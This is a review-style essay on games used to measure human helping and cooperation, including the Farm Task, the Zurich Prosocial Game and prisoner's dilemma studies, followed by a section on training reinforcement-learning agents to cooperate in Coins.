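Osborn Popp and Gureckis recruited 375 pairs online to play the Farm Task, their game about two farmers, and analysed the 314 pairs with complete data. Each pair played 12 rounds, each with a different layout. One player earns points from red vegetables and the other from purple ones, but either can carry both colours to the barn. The players take turns. On each turn, a player has ten seconds to click on a vegetable, the barn or a pass icon, and the player's avatar then walks there by the shortest route. The round ends when every vegetable is in the barn.

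Each player starts a round with 100 units of energy. Each step uses 1 unit for some pairs and 2 for others. A player's score is the number of vegetables of their own colour in the barn, multiplied by the energy they have left. All the vegetables reach the barn in the end, so the layout fixes how many each player has there, and players can change only how much energy is left. Picking up a partner's vegetable therefore helps by saving the partner the energy of walking to it. It may not help if the vegetable was right beside the partner, who then has to walk further for the next one.

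The number of points a player loses by helping also depends on the layout. If each step uses 1 unit of energy, a player with two vegetables of their own loses 8 points on a four-step detour, and a player with six loses 24. Osborn Popp and Gureckis had preregistered the energy a player spent on picking up the partner's vegetables as a measure, which treats these detours as equal. Most of their results use simpler measures, either the number of these pick-ups in a round or whether a player made any in a given round or turn.

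The researchers varied three things between pairs: the cost of a step, whether players could see each other's score and energy, and the size of the backpacks. Either both players could carry four vegetables at once, or one could carry five and the other three. As predicted, players helped more if their backpack was larger than their partner's, but none of the other preregistered predictions held up. The researchers found no effect of the overall cost of walking or of seeing the partner's score. The data on visibility were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They warn that their design may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of cost between pairs.

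The amount of help was far from normally distributed, so Osborn Popp and Gureckis also used regression models with weaker assumptions. These gave the following odds ratios, where a number above 1 means more help and below 1 means less.

| Circumstance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| **Helping at any point in a round** | |
| Player has a larger backpack | 3.82 |
| Layout has more of the partner's vegetables | 4.66 |
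| Layout has more of the player's own vegetables | 0.22 |
| Each patch contains only one colour | 0.25 |
| **Helping on a particular turn** | |
| Partner's nearest vegetable is farther away | 0.45 |
| Partner helped on the previous turn | 1.35 |
| Partner has helped more often so far | 1.26 |
| Player has more energy left | 1.27 |

If a player would otherwise help on 20% of turns, an odds ratio of 0.45 lowers that to about 10%, and one of 1.35 raises it to about 25%. The paper does not state how many extra steps the ratio of 0.45 refers to, so it is hard to tell from the table which influence was strongest.

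Players scored about 6 points less in rounds where they helped and about 30 points more in rounds where their partner helped them, after adjusting for the layout and other circumstances. On these averages, anyone who valued a partner's point at more than a fifth of one of their own had a reason to help.

### Selfish reasons to help in the Farm Task

Osborn Popp and Gureckis write that the rewards in the game discouraged helping, and that players who helped gave up energy without direct compensation. This isn't true of every turn, because a player also loses 5 units of energy by passing or by letting the ten seconds run out. If a step takes 1 unit, walking to a vegetable four steps away uses less energy than passing.

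This matters most when a player has delivered all of their own vegetables, because they still have to take turns until the partner finishes. Suppose Ann is in this position, she loses 1 unit per step, and two of Ben's vegetables are left. If she keeps passing, Ben needs three turns to pick up both vegetables and deliver them, and she loses 15 units. If she instead fetches one that is three steps from her and three from the barn, she loses 6 units walking and 2 more on the automatic steps that clear the barn door. Ben fetches the other, and the round ends after two of her turns. Helping saves her 7 units, or 28 points if she has four vegetables in the barn. If she loses 2 units per step, she loses 16 by helping, so passing is slightly better.

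Much of the help in the experiment may have been of this kind. Players helped more when the layout had few vegetables of their own and many of their partner's, which is when they would most often have had to choose between helping and passing. A larger backpack has a similar effect, because its owner needs fewer trips and finishes sooner. The loss of about 6 points in rounds with help suggests that helping brought no net gain in points, but that comparison may also be misleading, because a player with a slow partner loses more points by waiting and has more reasons to help.

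Players may also have wanted to finish sooner, as Osborn Popp and Gureckis acknowledge. This could explain why the overall energy required for walking made no detectable difference, since a player in a hurry has little reason to care about energy. Such a player would still prefer nearby vegetables, because longer walks take more time.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis compared people with a simple program that always goes to the nearest vegetable of either colour. They simulated pairs of these programs and checked how often each one helped after its partner had or hadn't helped on the previous turn. People helped much more often after receiving help, but the program showed no gap this large. This is good evidence that the pattern in people is not just a result of the layout and a habit of going to the nearest vegetable.

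The comparison does not rule out the other selfish explanations. Players may help to avoid the penalty for passing or to end the round sooner, and comparing them with the program cannot test either motive because the program never passes and does not plan beyond the next vegetable. A program that tries to keep as much of its own energy as possible would be a more useful comparison. If people helped more than that program did, they would be giving up points.

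The program also cannot show whether people were responding to the last turn or belonged to a helpful pair. In some pairs, both players may clear whatever is near them, while in others, both may keep to their own colour. Help would then often follow help across the whole sample, even if nobody reacted to the previous turn. The simulated pairs cannot produce this pattern because they all follow the same rule. The regression is better evidence of a response because it accounts for differences between individuals and how much the partner had helped so far. But a player who does respond may be hoping for more help in the remaining rounds.

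If passing carried no penalty, players would have one less selfish reason to help, but researchers would still have to interpret the passes. In the game from *Help me help you*, one player has a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to a particular room, and the other either passes or makes a move that might help. Helpers gather evidence about the goal before they begin to help, so an early pass may only mean that they don't yet know what their partner wants.

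### The Zurich Prosocial Game

In the Zurich Prosocial Game, researchers decide in advance when each chance to help will arise and what the participant must give up to help. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) introduced the game in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*. Two players move along separate paths through a maze, each trying to reach their own treasure, worth half a Swiss franc, before time runs out. Red and blue gates fall across the paths, and players need a key of the same colour to open each one. If the partner runs out of keys, the participant can use one of their own keys to open the partner's gate.

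The experimenters told participants that they would play each round with a different person at another European research institute, but all the partners were simulated. Participants could ignore the partner because the players were not competing for the same treasure. They had to decide whether to help before they knew if they would need the key themselves, since a blocked partner dropped out before the next gate fell. This made a refusal easy to identify, unlike in a game where a player might still be planning to help later.

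Each game has nine rounds. No help is necessary in one of them, and the other eight cover every combination of three conditions:

- **Reciprocity:** in half of these rounds, the partner has already opened a gate for the participant.
- **Cost:** in half, there is a 25% chance that the participant will later need the key they give away. In the rest, helping costs only time.
- **Distress:** in half, the partner's figure cries and sweats while it is stuck.

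Participants can see that their partner will have no chance to return their help later in the round, and they expect a new partner in the next one, so they cannot be helping in order to get help back. If the partner has not helped them earlier, they cannot be repaying help either, so these rounds are the game's closest measure of altruism. Comparing them with rounds in which the partner has already helped shows how much participants repay.

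Helping also has a clear cost. In a high-cost round, a participant who helps accepts a 25% chance of losing half a franc, an average loss of 0.125 francs, to give the partner a chance of winning half a franc.

Leiberg and colleagues set each person's time limit at their average time in four practice rounds plus five seconds, so that slower players would not seem less kind. They also tested attention by having a star worth 0.20 francs appear at a random place on the screen in some rounds. The number of stars people collected was not significantly related to how much they helped, so differences in helping were probably not due to some people failing to watch the whole screen.

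In the first experiment, 68 women played the game. They helped more if the partner had helped them, if helping required little sacrifice, and if the partner was in distress. A large sacrifice reduced help less when the partner had helped first. Distress had a much smaller effect than the other two conditions. In a second experiment, it increased help only when the partner had not already helped.

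Leiberg and colleagues also compared the scores with giving in a dictator game, in which a participant divides money with someone who has no say. People who helped more in the maze tended to give more money, but the correlation was moderate (0.35 in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second), so the two measures are not interchangeable.

The second experiment tested whether compassion training increases helping. One group took a one-day course in a meditation technique for developing warm feelings towards themselves and others, while a comparison group learned a memory technique. Participants played the game before the course and again two to five days after it. Of the 69 women who enrolled, the analysis included 27 in the compassion group and 32 in the memory group. Helping increased in the compassion group but did not change significantly in the memory group.

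This is weak evidence that the training caused the increase. The change within the compassion group was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), and the difference between the two groups' changes was borderline (p = 0.05). Leiberg and colleagues assigned people to courses based on available places and people's schedules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Hours of practice did not significantly predict the overall increase in helping. They predicted it only in rounds where the partner had not helped, and that result, from 19 people, was borderline in a one-sided test.

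Giving in the dictator game did not increase in either group. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that the training may have more effect on help motivated by compassion than on behaviour that follows norms of fairness or repayment. That would explain the results, but they note that they did not design the experiment to test it.

Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) provide stronger evidence about training in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*. Their nine-month study had 332 participants, some of whom received no training. Separate three-month modules trained attention, care and compassion, and taking other people's perspectives. Only the module on care and compassion increased altruistic behaviour. However, the measure of altruism combined the Zurich game with charitable donations, money games and other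 tasks, so the result does not show how much behaviour in the maze changed.

Participants described themselves as more helpful and generous after all three types of training, but these changes were unrelated to changes in their altruistic behaviour. A researcher who relied on questionnaires would therefore have concluded that all three worked.

### Different scores from the same game

Böckler and colleagues scored the Zurich game in two ways. One score was the share of keys that participants used to help. The other was how often they helped when it required a sacrifice minus how often they helped when it did not. Someone who always helps and someone who never helps both get zero on the second score, so it is informative only alongside the first.

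In *Back to the future*, Cernadas Curotto, Sander and colleagues (2022) counted how many times each player helped. They asked 24 people to spend a minute listing events that might happen to them in the coming year, and another 24 to spend a minute naming animals. Everyone then played a version of the Zurich game with ten chances to help. The first group helped 6.25 times on average and the second 4.46 times.

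More than half of this difference came from the four rounds in which the partner had already helped. In those rounds, the group that had thought about the future helped 1.04 more times on average. In the four rounds without earlier help, it helped only 0.50 more times, which was not a significant difference. Thinking about the future may therefore have made people more willing to repay help without making them more altruistic. The experiment had too few participants (48) to settle this, but the total alone would not show the possibility.

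In three rounds, Cernadas Curotto and colleagues also made a star worth 20 points appear just as the partner got stuck, so participants had to choose between helping and increasing their own score. Participants could see immediately what they would give up by helping, whereas in the original game they had to imagine needing a key later. However, the points were not worth money, so even this sacrifice was small.

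In the second of three studies in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?* (Brohmer, Fauler and colleagues, 2019), 162 students had three chances to help, each time with a spare key and plenty of time left, so helping required almost no sacrifice. People with a higher social value orientation helped more. A difference of 45 degrees, roughly the difference between caring only about one's own points and caring equally about the partner's, was associated with about one more act of help out of three.

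Participants' expectations of their partner predicted helping more strongly. Brohmer and colleagues asked them after the game how likely the partner would have been to help them in the same situation, and those who thought it more likely had helped more. This could mean that people help those they expect to be kind, even when there is nothing to gain. But people who had just helped may have assumed that others would do the same, and most participants doubted that the partner was human.

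### Separating altruism from investment

Players in the original Zurich game have no hope of future help, so the game cannot measure how much people help because they expect something back. Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026) adapted the game to measure this in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*. Their 297 participants played six rounds in which a stuck partner might be able to return the help later, and six in which the partner clearly could not. In both kinds of round, participants who helped risked losing something they might need themselves.

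The score is the amount a player helps in rounds where help could be returned minus the amount in rounds where it could not. If Ann helps in five of the six rounds where her help could be returned and in two of the six where it could not, Keupp and colleagues would treat the difference of three as strategic help. The two acts of help that could not be returned are better evidence of altruism. In the experiment, most differences were positive, which suggests that people helped partly in the hope of getting help back.

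A difference of zero is again ambiguous, because it could come from someone who helped in all twelve rounds or someone who never helped. Researchers should therefore report the two amounts as well as the difference. The difference also contains the random variation in both amounts, which is a problem when each comes from only six rounds.

A player can also show a positive difference without calculating. Keupp and colleagues note that people may simply feel closer to someone they expect to deal with again. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who did better on a planning puzzle helped slightly less strategically, possibly because good planners expected the partner to take their help and give nothing back. Together, seven measures of planning, patience and risk-taking explained only about 10% of the variation in strategic help.

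Leiberg and colleagues' rounds can distinguish altruism from repayment, and Keupp and colleagues' can distinguish altruism from investment, but neither version of the game separates all three motives. A combined game would need rounds in which the partner has not helped and cannot help later, rounds in which the partner has helped but cannot do so again, and rounds in which the partner has not helped but might later. The same people could play all of them, giving up the same amount each time they help.

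Researchers use the same kind of subtraction with money games. In a trust game, a participant sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner can send some back. In a dictator game, the partner can't send anything back. Keupp and colleagues subtracted what each person gave in a dictator game from what they gave in a trust game. Böckler and colleagues measured strategic giving by subtracting dictator-game gifts from what people gave when the recipient could punish them.

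Most of Keupp and colleagues' participants gave the same amount in the trust game and the dictator game. Their strategic scores from the money games did not correlate with those from the maze. Neither score correlated with behaviour in another game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue towards larger payoffs or stop. The small variation in the money-game scores may partly explain these results. But Keupp and colleagues think it more likely that strategic helping is not a single trait, and that people who invest in a partner in one game may not do so in another.

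## Whether these games measure moral behaviour

A helpful move is evidence of a moral motive only if the player knows that it benefits the partner, could have done something else, gives something up to make it, and is not helping just to get something in return. In the kitchen game, a chef who drops an onion on the green square by mistake fails the first condition, and one who has no other way to free their hands fails the second. A chef who would otherwise be waiting at a full stove gives nothing up by helping, and one who expects an onion back may be helping only for that reason.

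Knowledge and choice are conditions of moral responsibility in general. Stanley and colleagues give the example of Makoa, who unknowingly passes a disease to Akiko and is to blame only if he knew about the disease or should have known. The demands about sacrifice and return are stricter than everyday morality, since people can do the right thing without giving anything up, and many regard returning a favour as a duty. Researchers need these demands because help that takes no sacrifice or benefits the helper looks the same whether or not the player cares about the partner.

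### What the scores might measure instead

The best argument for the method is that questionnaires and everyday observation are worse. Anyone can claim to be generous in a questionnaire, and an observer rarely knows what a helper gave up or hoped to gain. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences and constraints*, argue that economic games can reveal private preferences in ways that interviews and observation cannot. A researcher can set how many points a player gives up to help, keep the players anonymous and remove any chance of repayment. If players still help under these conditions, a wish for more points does not explain it.

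The best argument against the view that these games measure moral behaviour is that players have many non-moral reasons to make the same moves. In most of the games described so far, at least one such reason could explain what players do.

| Game | Another explanation for helpful play | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal social situation | Players repeat whatever brought them points | Knowledge |
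| One-minute prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation pays when the partner can respond quickly | No return |
| Cooperation-Competition Foraging game | The less skilled player gains by sharing, and racing is tiring | Cost |
| Farm Task | Helping can avoid a penalty or end the round sooner | Cost |
| Zurich Prosocial Game | Participants may want the experimenter's approval | No return |

Obedience is especially hard to rule out, because every experimenter has to tell participants how to play. Hauge, Ferris and Seidler (2023), in *Individual differences in cooperative and competitive play strategies*, found that instructions can change even small movements. They had 20 pairs play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. They told players to score as many points against each other as possible in some games, and as few as possible in others. They paid everyone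 a flat $10 an hour, regardless of score.

Players who had been told to cooperate hit the ball closer to the middle of the paddle, which made its path easier to predict. The rank correlation between the cooperative instruction and distance from the middle was −0.58. Someone who saw only the movements might have concluded that these players were considerate by nature.

Skill probably mattered too. Women described themselves as more prosocial than men did, but pairs of women missed more balls when cooperating. They also missed more when competing, so the difference is more likely to come from practice with video games than from willingness to cooperate.

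Critics of economic games in general raise further problems. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, list six from the economists Steven Levitt and John List:

- Experimenters are watching the players.
- The players' choices are unlikely to stay anonymous.
- Context affects behaviour, and experimenters cannot fully control it.
- The stakes differ from those in real life.
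- Participants differ from the people involved in most real-world behaviour.
- The rules put artificial limits on options and time.

Real-time play loosens the limits on options, but does nothing about the watching. In the face-to-face foraging game, the partner is watching as well.

### Live and delayed partners

If people feel more obligation towards someone playing at the same moment, they should cooperate more with live partners even when neither player can respond to the other's move. Evans, Kogler and Sleegers (2021) tested this in *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the study's plan before the researchers collected data.

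Researchers recruited 1,238 people online for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which a player could give up 100 points so that the partner received 200. Some participants got a partner only after the researchers had collected everyone's choices. Others had a partner before choosing but learned the result a week later. A third group had a partner and learned the result as soon as both players had chosen and answered a few questions.

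Neither having a partner beforehand nor getting the result immediately had a significant effect on cooperation. People with a higher social value orientation cooperated more, but they were no more sensitive to these two factors than other participants.

The estimates make a large increase in cooperation unlikely. If 60% of people cooperate when they get a partner afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate when the partner is assigned beforehand is about 48% to 63%. From the same 60% baseline, the interval for giving immediate results is about 52% to 66%.

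These results are consistent with the very high cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's continuous game, where players could see and respond to each other's switches. Evans and colleagues' participants could only wait for a result. Together, the experiments suggest that continuous play increases cooperation because players can respond to each other, and that knowing another person is there adds little. This supports the view that cooperation in fast games is largely strategic.

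### "I cooperate" and "I cheat"

In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) kept the payoffs the same and changed only the names of the choices. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new partner whose photograph appeared on the screen. In each round, they could give up 10 cents so that the partner received 20. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B". After each round, they could spend 1 to 9 cents to take ten times that amount from the partner.

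Mieth and colleagues separated punishment by what the two players had done. They also used rounds in which both players had cooperated to estimate how often people punish for no particular reason, and took this into account. The table shows the effect of the moral labels, with effect sizes in brackets. The researchers describe an effect of 0.08 as small.

| Behaviour | Experiment 1 (98 people) | Experiment 2 (93 people) |
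|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | no significant change (0.01) | increase (0.08) |
| Cooperator punishes a defector ("moral") | increase (0.11) | increase (0.06) |
| Defector punishes a defector ("hypocritical") | increase (0.05) | increase (0.07) |
| Defector punishes a cooperator ("antisocial") | no significant change (0.02) | no significant change (0.01) |

The increase in punishment is good evidence that people bring moral standards to these games. A participant who cared only about money would never punish, whatever the labels, because punishing costs money and the two players never meet again. Punishment also meets the other conditions for a moral reading, although it harms the other player instead of helping them.

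Participants may also have taken the word "cheat" as a sign of what the experimenters disapproved of. If they only wanted to please the experimenters, we might expect them to have cooperated more in the first experiment too, and they did not. But this does not rule out the explanation, because cooperating meant giving up 10 cents, while punishing could cost as little as 1 cent.

In the second experiment, partners who had cooperated also punished participants who defected against them, taking a random amount between 10 and 90 cents. Mieth and colleagues suggest that moral norms affect cooperation more when other people enforce them.

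Self-interest could also explain this result. Defecting gained a participant 10 cents in every round, but half the partners cooperated, and defecting against one of them led to an average fine of about 50 cents. Cooperating therefore earned about 15 cents more per round on average. A button marked "I cheat" may simply have helped participants understand why they were losing money.

According to Mieth and colleagues, most earlier studies also found that moral labels increased cooperation. A few found no effect, and one early experiment found less cooperation when the choices were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labelled with letters. Researchers who compare cooperation across games therefore need to compare the games' wording as well as their payoffs.

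Players' behaviour also depends on how much attention they can spare. In Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, about half of the 206 participants had to classify tones while they played. These participants cooperated less, and those who did cooperate were less likely to punish defectors for defecting. They also punished more indiscriminately. Real-time games keep players busy, so someone who ignores a partner in a fast game may be overloaded rather than indifferent.

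### Simulated partners and suspicion

The partners in all three experiments were computer programs, which give researchers control they cannot have with live pairs. Every participant met ten cooperators and ten defectors, so nobody could seem harsh merely because they had met worse partners.

The drawback is that these games involve some deception. Unlike Leiberg and colleagues, Mieth and colleagues told no cover story in the experiment with tones, but they showed photographs of faces and did not reveal until the end that the partners were programs. They then reminded participants that they could withdraw their data, and nobody did.

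Economists essentially ban deception, partly because it can make people distrust later experiments, while psychologists tend to weigh its harms against its benefits. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) compared deception with disclosure across six studies that used economic games. In some studies, the researchers let participants believe that the other players were real. In the others, they told participants beforehand that the other players were fictitious and asked them to act as if the players were real.

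Only one of seven measures differed significantly. It came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought the proposer was real would accept slightly lower offers.

Binder and colleagues' summary of the studies is weak evidence that deception makes no difference. It lists only 249 of the 1,843 players as deceived, and it compares whole studies that may have differed in other ways. Its estimate of how deception affects the odds of sharing money is compatible with anything from a 72% reduction to a 42% increase.

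If the finding is right, it also makes it harder to treat these games as measures of moral behaviour. People cannot help a player they know to be fictitious, so if they give that player just as much as a real one, the amount they give is not enough to show concern for the real player.

A participant who thinks the partner is a program has no moral reason to help, so refusing to help is poor evidence of how that participant treats people. A participant who helps anyway may be acting out of habit or trying to please the experimenter.

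Participants may doubt that their partner is real even when researchers are honest with them. Evans and colleagues deceived nobody, but when they asked participants how far they felt they were interacting with a real person, the average answer was 5.47 out of 10. The average was no higher with live partners, and a few participants wrote that they did not believe they had a partner. These doubts were unrelated to whether people cooperated, so suspicion may not have changed the cooperation rate, but it makes individual choices harder to interpret.

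Researchers can sometimes control what participants respond to without deceiving them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez wanted everyone in one of their ultimatum games to respond to the same offer of £5. They used an offer that a real person had made in a pilot session and matched that person with one randomly selected participant, whose response determined what was paid.

A real-time game could use recordings of real players in a similar way, but a recording cannot react when a participant does something that ought to change the partner's behaviour. For that, the researcher needs either a live partner or a program. Telling participants that the partner is a program would be honest, but the experiment would then be about how people treat programs.

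### Personality and repeated play

If these games reveal moral character, considerate people should help more, and each person should behave similarly with different partners. In *Influence of interpersonal personality traits on cooperative and competitive behavior*, Manivasagam, Ruß and colleagues tested this at the University of Göttingen using the Cooperation-Competition Foraging game. They divided 125 men into groups of five and paired each man with every other member of his group, which produced 245 pairings after dropouts.

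The men had already described their personalities in a questionnaire, which the researchers used to score communion (warmth towards others) and agency (assertiveness). Men with higher communion scores played in pairs that collected a smaller share of single targets, the ones a player takes alone. The correlation was only −0.15, so communion accounted for about 2% of the variation. The published p-values also seem to be based on counting each pair twice, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

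An analysis of whole pairs gave similar results. Pairs with higher average communion cooperated more, but the two men's play in previous sessions with other partners was a stronger predictor (coefficient 0.36, compared with −0.23 for communion). Agency and reaction speed had no significant effect.

The link with previous sessions could reflect a lasting tendency or something learned from the last partner. Manivasagam and colleagues noticed that some men seemed to impose the same level of cooperation on every partner, which suggests a lasting tendency. But cooperation increased over the four sessions, so a man could look more cooperative simply because the researchers tested him later.

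Within a session, pairs behaved very consistently from one five-minute block to the next, with a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence of stable character than it seems, because two players can settle into a routine that neither would follow with someone else.

Personality research also raises doubts about which moral motive the games measure. According to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, people who scored high on politeness, a tendency to respect others and follow social norms, gave more in economic games. Compassion made no difference when real money was at stake. Following a norm of fairness may well count as moral behaviour, but a researcher should not describe it as sympathy. Real-time games in which the partner visibly struggles may appeal more to compassion, as Leiberg and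 colleagues intended with their crying figures.

### Helping outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared games with real requests for help. They brought 363 people to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the second day, the participants played seven one-shot economic games. On the third, the researchers paid each person £30 in notes and coins. As each participant left, a research assistant asked for help carrying two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or asked for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Each participant faced only one request.

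The researchers calculated 48 correlations between choices in the games and responses to the requests. Only one was significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about two. *Variability in repeated economic games* puts the correlation in this experiment at 0.03. It also reports that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez later reviewed the wider literature and found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and social behaviour in the field, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in that behaviour.

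The London experiment could easily have missed a correlation of that size. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request, and with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Only 12% refused to carry the boxes, so there was little variation to predict. But even when the researchers combined the 180 people whom the assistant had asked for money, no choice in the games significantly predicted donations.

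Measurement error is another reason for low correlations. Someone who refuses to lend a phone may be in a hurry that day, and someone who gives nothing in a single game may have misunderstood it. Binder and colleagues cite correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 between people's choices in the same economic games six weeks apart, and 0.36 after 124 days. They conclude that the games are too unreliable to judge individuals.

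A standard formula shows how much this matters:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game × reliability of outside measure)

Suppose the true correlation between generosity in a game and everyday helpfulness is 0.5. If the reliability of one game is 0.36 and that of one everyday act is 0.1 (a guess), the expected correlation between one game and one act is 0.5 × √(0.36 × 0.1), or only about 0.09.

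Averaging *n* measurements that each have reliability *r* raises the reliability to *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of seven games would have a reliability of 0.80, and the average of 14 everyday acts would have a reliability of 0.61. The expected correlation between the two averages would rise to 0.35.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, found the same kind of improvement in practice. They recorded people's helpful behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds.

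This is encouraging for games as a measure of people's general tendencies, but it means researchers should not judge anyone on one session. Hundreds of moves in a single real-time game cannot replace several sessions, because they were all made on the same day with the same partner.

Some other studies have linked behaviour in experiments to important decisions. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* describes research in which medical students who were less altruistic in an experiment were more likely to choose high-income specialties and less likely to report plans to work in underserved areas.

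Binder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between how much money people shared in a dictator game and their answers to a questionnaire about helping in everyday life. This is larger than the average of 0.14, but people may describe themselves as more helpful than they are. Answers to their questionnaire about punishing others poorly predicted punishment in games.

These studies used ordinary economic games, so they are only indirect evidence about real-time ones. Real-time games might predict everyday helping better, because the player has to notice that someone needs help and interrupt what they are doing. But they might predict it worse, because differences in speed and skill add error. Comparing both kinds of game with the same people's everyday behaviour would show which predicts it better.

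### The Morality Game

Participants in the Farm Task had to discover for themselves that they could help. The instructions on the Morality Game, an online platform from Stanley and colleagues, present the tasks as moral decisions that may affect real people. Participants there have no set objective, such as winning.

The experiments with "I cheat" suggest that instructions pointing out a moral question could change behaviour. Games with these instructions may be useful for studying what people do when they are thinking about right and wrong, but the results may not apply where nobody raises the question. Researchers could measure the difference by running the same game with and without the instructions.

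Each game is a tree that branches at every choice or chance event. Participants can see the payoffs, the probabilities of chance events and the probability of meeting the same partner in the next round. A researcher can therefore work out how each option affects the partner, what the player gives up, and whether the player might hope for something in return. But participants have to understand the diagram. In Evans and colleagues' much simpler game, a quarter of participants got at least one of four comprehension questions wrong.

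Using the same format for every study makes replication easier. A researcher can copy all the settings of an earlier experiment at the press of a button, change one and run the new version. The platform also stores the data from every study in the same form. Stanley and colleagues contrast this with oTree, a programming toolkit that supports a much wider range of experiments, including continuous-time games. Researchers who use oTree design their own screens and procedures, so their results are harder to combine.

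The platform measures cooperation by comparing the total payoff of the chosen option with the highest total available, and a difference of zero is a perfect score. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, a player chooses between 3 points for each person and 5 for themselves with 1 for their partner. Both options total 6 points, so the player gets a perfect score either way. Because the measure only captures whether players maximise their combined points, researchers studying altruism need to look separately at what the player gave up and what the partner gained.

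Researchers can also add artificial players, set how much these players value others, and give them reaction times that make them seem human. These players raise the same problems of deception and suspicion as other simulated partners.

Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that the display could distort behaviour by drawing attention to a few factors. They compare the display to a dating profile that lists height as a number, which makes people care more about height than they would in person. They therefore want researchers to run field studies alongside the online experiments to test whether the results predict cooperation elsewhere.

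Game trees are a poor fit for continuous play because they have no loops, so a game can never return to an earlier state. In Friedman and Oprea's game with eight subperiods, each subperiod has four possible outcomes, so a complete tree would have 4⁸, or 65,536, endings. With a hundred subperiods, the number of endings would have 61 digits. A Markov game can describe the same minute of play using only the two players' current actions and the time left, because play can move back and forth between the same states.

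Trees also leave out the movement between choices. Playing several trees with the same partner restores some of the interaction because each player can respond to the last round, but neither can respond while the other is still deciding.

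## Training artificial agents to cooperate in these games

Researchers can train artificial agents to play Coins by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring more reward than expected. If each agent's reward is its own score, both usually learn to take every coin they can reach, whatever its colour. McKee and colleagues trained such agents for 50 million steps against copies of themselves. The agents soon became good at collecting coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone.

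### Why selfish agents take every coin

Suppose an agent is standing next to a coin of its partner's colour. It gets 1 point for taking the coin and nothing for leaving it. The partner's loss of 2 points is not part of the agent's reward, so it has no direct effect on what the agent learns. The agent also loses points when the partner takes its coins, but early in training this happens equally often whether the agent takes the partner's coins or leaves them, so leaving them never appears to increase the agent's reward.

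Greedy play also earns more reward over a whole game if it does not change how the partner plays, as the earlier example with 20 coins showed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) likewise finds, from average rewards per step, that Coins is a prisoner's dilemma.

Selfish agents could still cooperate if each expected the other to retaliate against defection. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4. If a player defects and their partner then defects forever, the player gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round, compared with continued cooperation. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1 ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ), which means γ must be at least 1/3.

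The discount factor at which agents switch from defecting to cooperating depends on the payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which this threshold is 1/2, so an experiment that finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm. The paper argues that a reported cooperation rate reflects choices such as the agents' architecture and the discount factor at least as much as the algorithm.

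Even with a high discount factor, an agent can learn that greed leads to retaliation only if its partners retaliate. Two agents that start by moving at random do not retaliate, and by the time they can find coins reliably, both try to take every coin.

### Rewards that include the partner

The most direct remedy is to count the partner's points as part of the agent's reward. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) adapted social value orientation for this purpose. Each agent had a target angle and received a penalty when the actual division of rewards differed from it. An angle captures only proportions, so 1 point each and 10 points each fit a 45-degree target equally well. For Coins, McKee and colleagues replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

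reward = own points × cos θ + partner's points × sin θ

At 0 degrees, the agent's reward is its own score. At 45 degrees, both weights are about 0.71, which gives these values:

| Event | Reward at 0° | Reward at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a coin of its own colour | 1 | 0.71 |
| Agent takes a coin of the partner's colour | 1 | −0.71 |
| Agent leaves the partner's coin and the partner takes it | 0 | 0.71 |
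| Agent leaves the partner's coin and nobody takes it | 0 | 0 |

The −0.71 comes from 1 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71. An agent whose angle is above about 18 degrees should leave a coin that its partner would otherwise collect. This is the same break-even angle as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If nobody else would collect the coin, the break-even angle is about 27 degrees.

McKee and colleagues trained agents at 0 and 45 degrees. The 45-degree agents learned to avoid their partner's coins, and their joint score rose markedly, while the selfish 0-degree agents' joint score stayed near zero. But the 45-degree agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins. This may be because, under the formula, an agent that cannot yet tell the colours apart gains 0.71 from half the coins it takes and loses 0.71 from the other half, so at first it has no incentive to collect coins.

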